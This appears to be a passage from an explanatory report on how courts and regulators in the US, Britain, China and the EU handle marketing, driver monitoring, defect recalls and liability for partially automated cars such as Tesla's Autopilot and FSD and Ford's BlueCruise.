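Customers have had a harder time than the DMV holding Tesla to its statements. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

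That ruling is about whether the customers can sue together, not whether Tesla told the truth. The drivers have asked the full court to take up the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. A group claim based on Elon Musk's posts would probably face the same difficulty, since owners didn't all read the same posts.

#### Britain, China and the European Union

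Section 78 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as able to drive themselves. A company that used one of these terms to sell a Level 2 car would be breaking the law. When Moss and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, the government had consulted on the terms but had not yet fixed the list. It planned to do so through secondary legislation later that year.

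A list is easier to enforce than a general ban on misleading names, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that each name confuses people. But companies can invent new names, and pictures and tone can also oversell a system, as in the AutonoDrive video. The British act also bans marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself, which could cover some of these cases.

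In April 2025, China's industry ministry met carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do. Reuters reported that the ministry had also barred the terms "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements for such systems. A separate mandatory safety standard, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, covers Levels 3 and 4, so it does not set the rules for cars that the driver must supervise.

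Tesla offered to change the system's name in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, Digital Trends reports.

Similar software now has different names in different countries, but comparing those countries would not isolate the name's effect on how well drivers supervise the software, because their roads, drivers and monitoring rules also differ. A better test would give randomly chosen new owners in one country a different name for the software, then compare how long they and other new owners looked away from the road.

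### How closely a car must monitor the driver

Since July 2026, European Union law has required every new car, with or without partial automation, to have a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h (31 mph), the car must warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds.

UN Regulation 171 deals specifically with Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. A car approved under it must check whether the driver is still engaged, prompt a driver who has looked away for about 5 seconds, and escalate if the driver doesn't respond. The EU and many other countries accept these approvals. To enter Europe, Tesla also relies on an exemption for new technology, the subject of its Article 39 dossier. The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, and Digital Trends reported that an EU-wide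 vote would come in December at the earliest.

The United States has no equivalent performance standard for driver monitoring. Euro NCAP and IIHS apply stricter tests to driver monitoring than American law requires, but they only publish ratings, and a manufacturer can accept a bad one. After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB concluded that the country urgently needs a standard.

NTSB (2026) set out six recommendations in letters dated April 14.

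| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what each system can do |
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require them to record what the automation was doing, which alerts it gave and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and alerts drivers sooner |
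| Ford | Make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars |
| Ford | Make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on, and limit speeding more tightly |

The proposal on short glances addresses a weakness that the San Antonio crash exposed. A stricter limit on how long a single glance can last, such as the EU's 3.5 seconds, would not fix that weakness.

Maximum speeds would help even if the driver ignored every alert. In the 2022 Mach-E, for example, a lower maximum would have kept the hands-free mode to speeds at which the car had some chance of stopping by itself for a stationary vehicle. But the NTSB asked only for guidelines on this, which manufacturers can ignore.

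The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules. It asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days, by July 13. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to respond to such recommendations, but neither the department nor Ford has to carry them out.

The process can be slow. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then make them compulsory. In 2026, the NTSB closed both requests and replaced them with the new one. It also closed a 2017 recommendation that manufacturers report crashes and the miles driven with the automation on, and judged NHTSA's response unacceptable. None of the six new recommendations covers mileage, so even if NHTSA adopted all of them, outsiders couldn't calculate crash rates.

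Two other measures would reduce the need for a quick takeover. A recent federal standard for emergency braking covers stationary vehicles at highway speeds and in the dark, the conditions of both Ford crashes. The NTSB also repeated its call for all new vehicles to detect alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. NHTSA has missed the legal deadline for requiring such technology.

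### When a weak safeguard counts as a defect

NHTSA can also investigate possible defects and seek a recall after a car is on sale. A system can count as defective even if no part is broken. In the largest case so far on Level 2 supervision, the problem was that Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it.

The case began in August 2021, when NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes at emergency scenes, most of which had lights, flares or cones to warn drivers. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all its cars on American roads. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily.

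Owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere, because Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. Digital Trends describes the changes:

- more prominent visual alerts
- a simpler way to switch the automated steering on and off
- additional checks on the driver
- suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged

The larger alerts should help drivers who overlook a small icon, and the threat of suspension gives drivers a reason to respond. But the changes don't warn a driver who is already looking at a parked fire engine that the car may not stop for it.

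In April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update, as well as its own tests. Those crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, since it could still have prevented others, and a high installation rate doesn't prove that it worked.

A software recall is a good opportunity to test whether the update works, because the same people drive the same cars before and after it. Tesla could compare crashes per mile in the two periods, or how quickly drivers braked when a hazard appeared. Counting attention reminders would be misleading, because the update changed the reminders. The month-long Autopilot study by Mueller and colleagues can't show whether the update worked, because its drivers used software from before the recall.

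NHTSA has since opened two investigations of FSD.

| Investigation | Opened | Vehicles | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot remedy is adequate | April 2024 | About 2 million recalled | Inquiry opened after crashes in updated cars |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million at first, now 3,203,754 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.88 million | NHTSA gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to answer its questions |

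Digital Trends' timeline from October 2026 gives no outcome for any of the three. The vehicle counts cover cars that might have the problem, whether or not they have crashed.

The visibility investigation is the most relevant to takeovers. FSD is supposed to detect when glare, airborne dust or similar conditions obscure its cameras' view, and to warn the driver. NHTSA is concerned that both the original and the updated software may fail to do this. The system could then fail without warning, and fog or glare might also make it hard for the driver to see the road. Reuters linked the move to an engineering analysis with nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends. This more detailed stage of investigation can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

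The other FSD investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. By December 2025 it covered 62 complaints, up from 58 reported incidents in October (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many drivers involved in crashes said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

Tesla responds that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene. CNA reports that, according to the company, Autopilot and FSD both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for stopping a car that is about to run a red light. That duty doesn't rule out a defect in the car, so NHTSA can still ask whether the car makes such mistakes too often, or too suddenly for an attentive person to correct.

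### Dividing the blame between driver and manufacturer

American juries can also divide responsibility. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and was looking for it on the floor when the car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

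McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla had asked the judge to decide the main claims in its favour without a jury. She refused, holding in a 70-page opinion that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary* discusses the opinion.

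The family's lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also criticised the name Autopilot. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame and that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash. It pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a sign that jurors accepted both main theories about the design. The jurors did not consider McGee's distraction a complete defence for Tesla.

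Tesla's third of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim and made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026). If the cap is based on the $42.6 million, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

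In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court had not announced a decision by November 9, when Curley (2026) reported Tesla's latest arguments in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

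The two sides disagree most about what a company owes people whom a careless customer might hurt. Tesla says carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). A manufacturers' trade association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent recklessness (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026).

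The victims' side answers that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla also objects that references to Musk's statements misled the jury. If the appeals court rejects that objection, companies will have more reason to watch what their executives say about supervision.

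Tesla's argument is strongest when no reasonable design could have prevented what the driver did, and weaker when the carelessness was predictable and a practical safeguard would have reduced it. Drivers using partial automation often look away, and Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads. But that restriction might not have prevented this crash, since McGee could also have dropped his phone while driving manually.

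It mattered that the victims were bystanders. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, his 67 percent share of the blame would have left him with nothing in most states, which deny compensation to anyone mostly at fault. In the others he could have recovered a third of his losses. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver, so a manufacturer might pay nothing in many cases even if a jury found the same faults in its design.

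In 2023, a jury in Riverside, California, found for Tesla over a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a motorway and hit a tree. Fortune (2023) reports that the survivors blamed a manufacturing defect in Autopilot. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on. The Riverside jury had to decide whether Autopilot had malfunctioned, whereas the Florida jury could find Tesla partly responsible even if the system had worked as designed.
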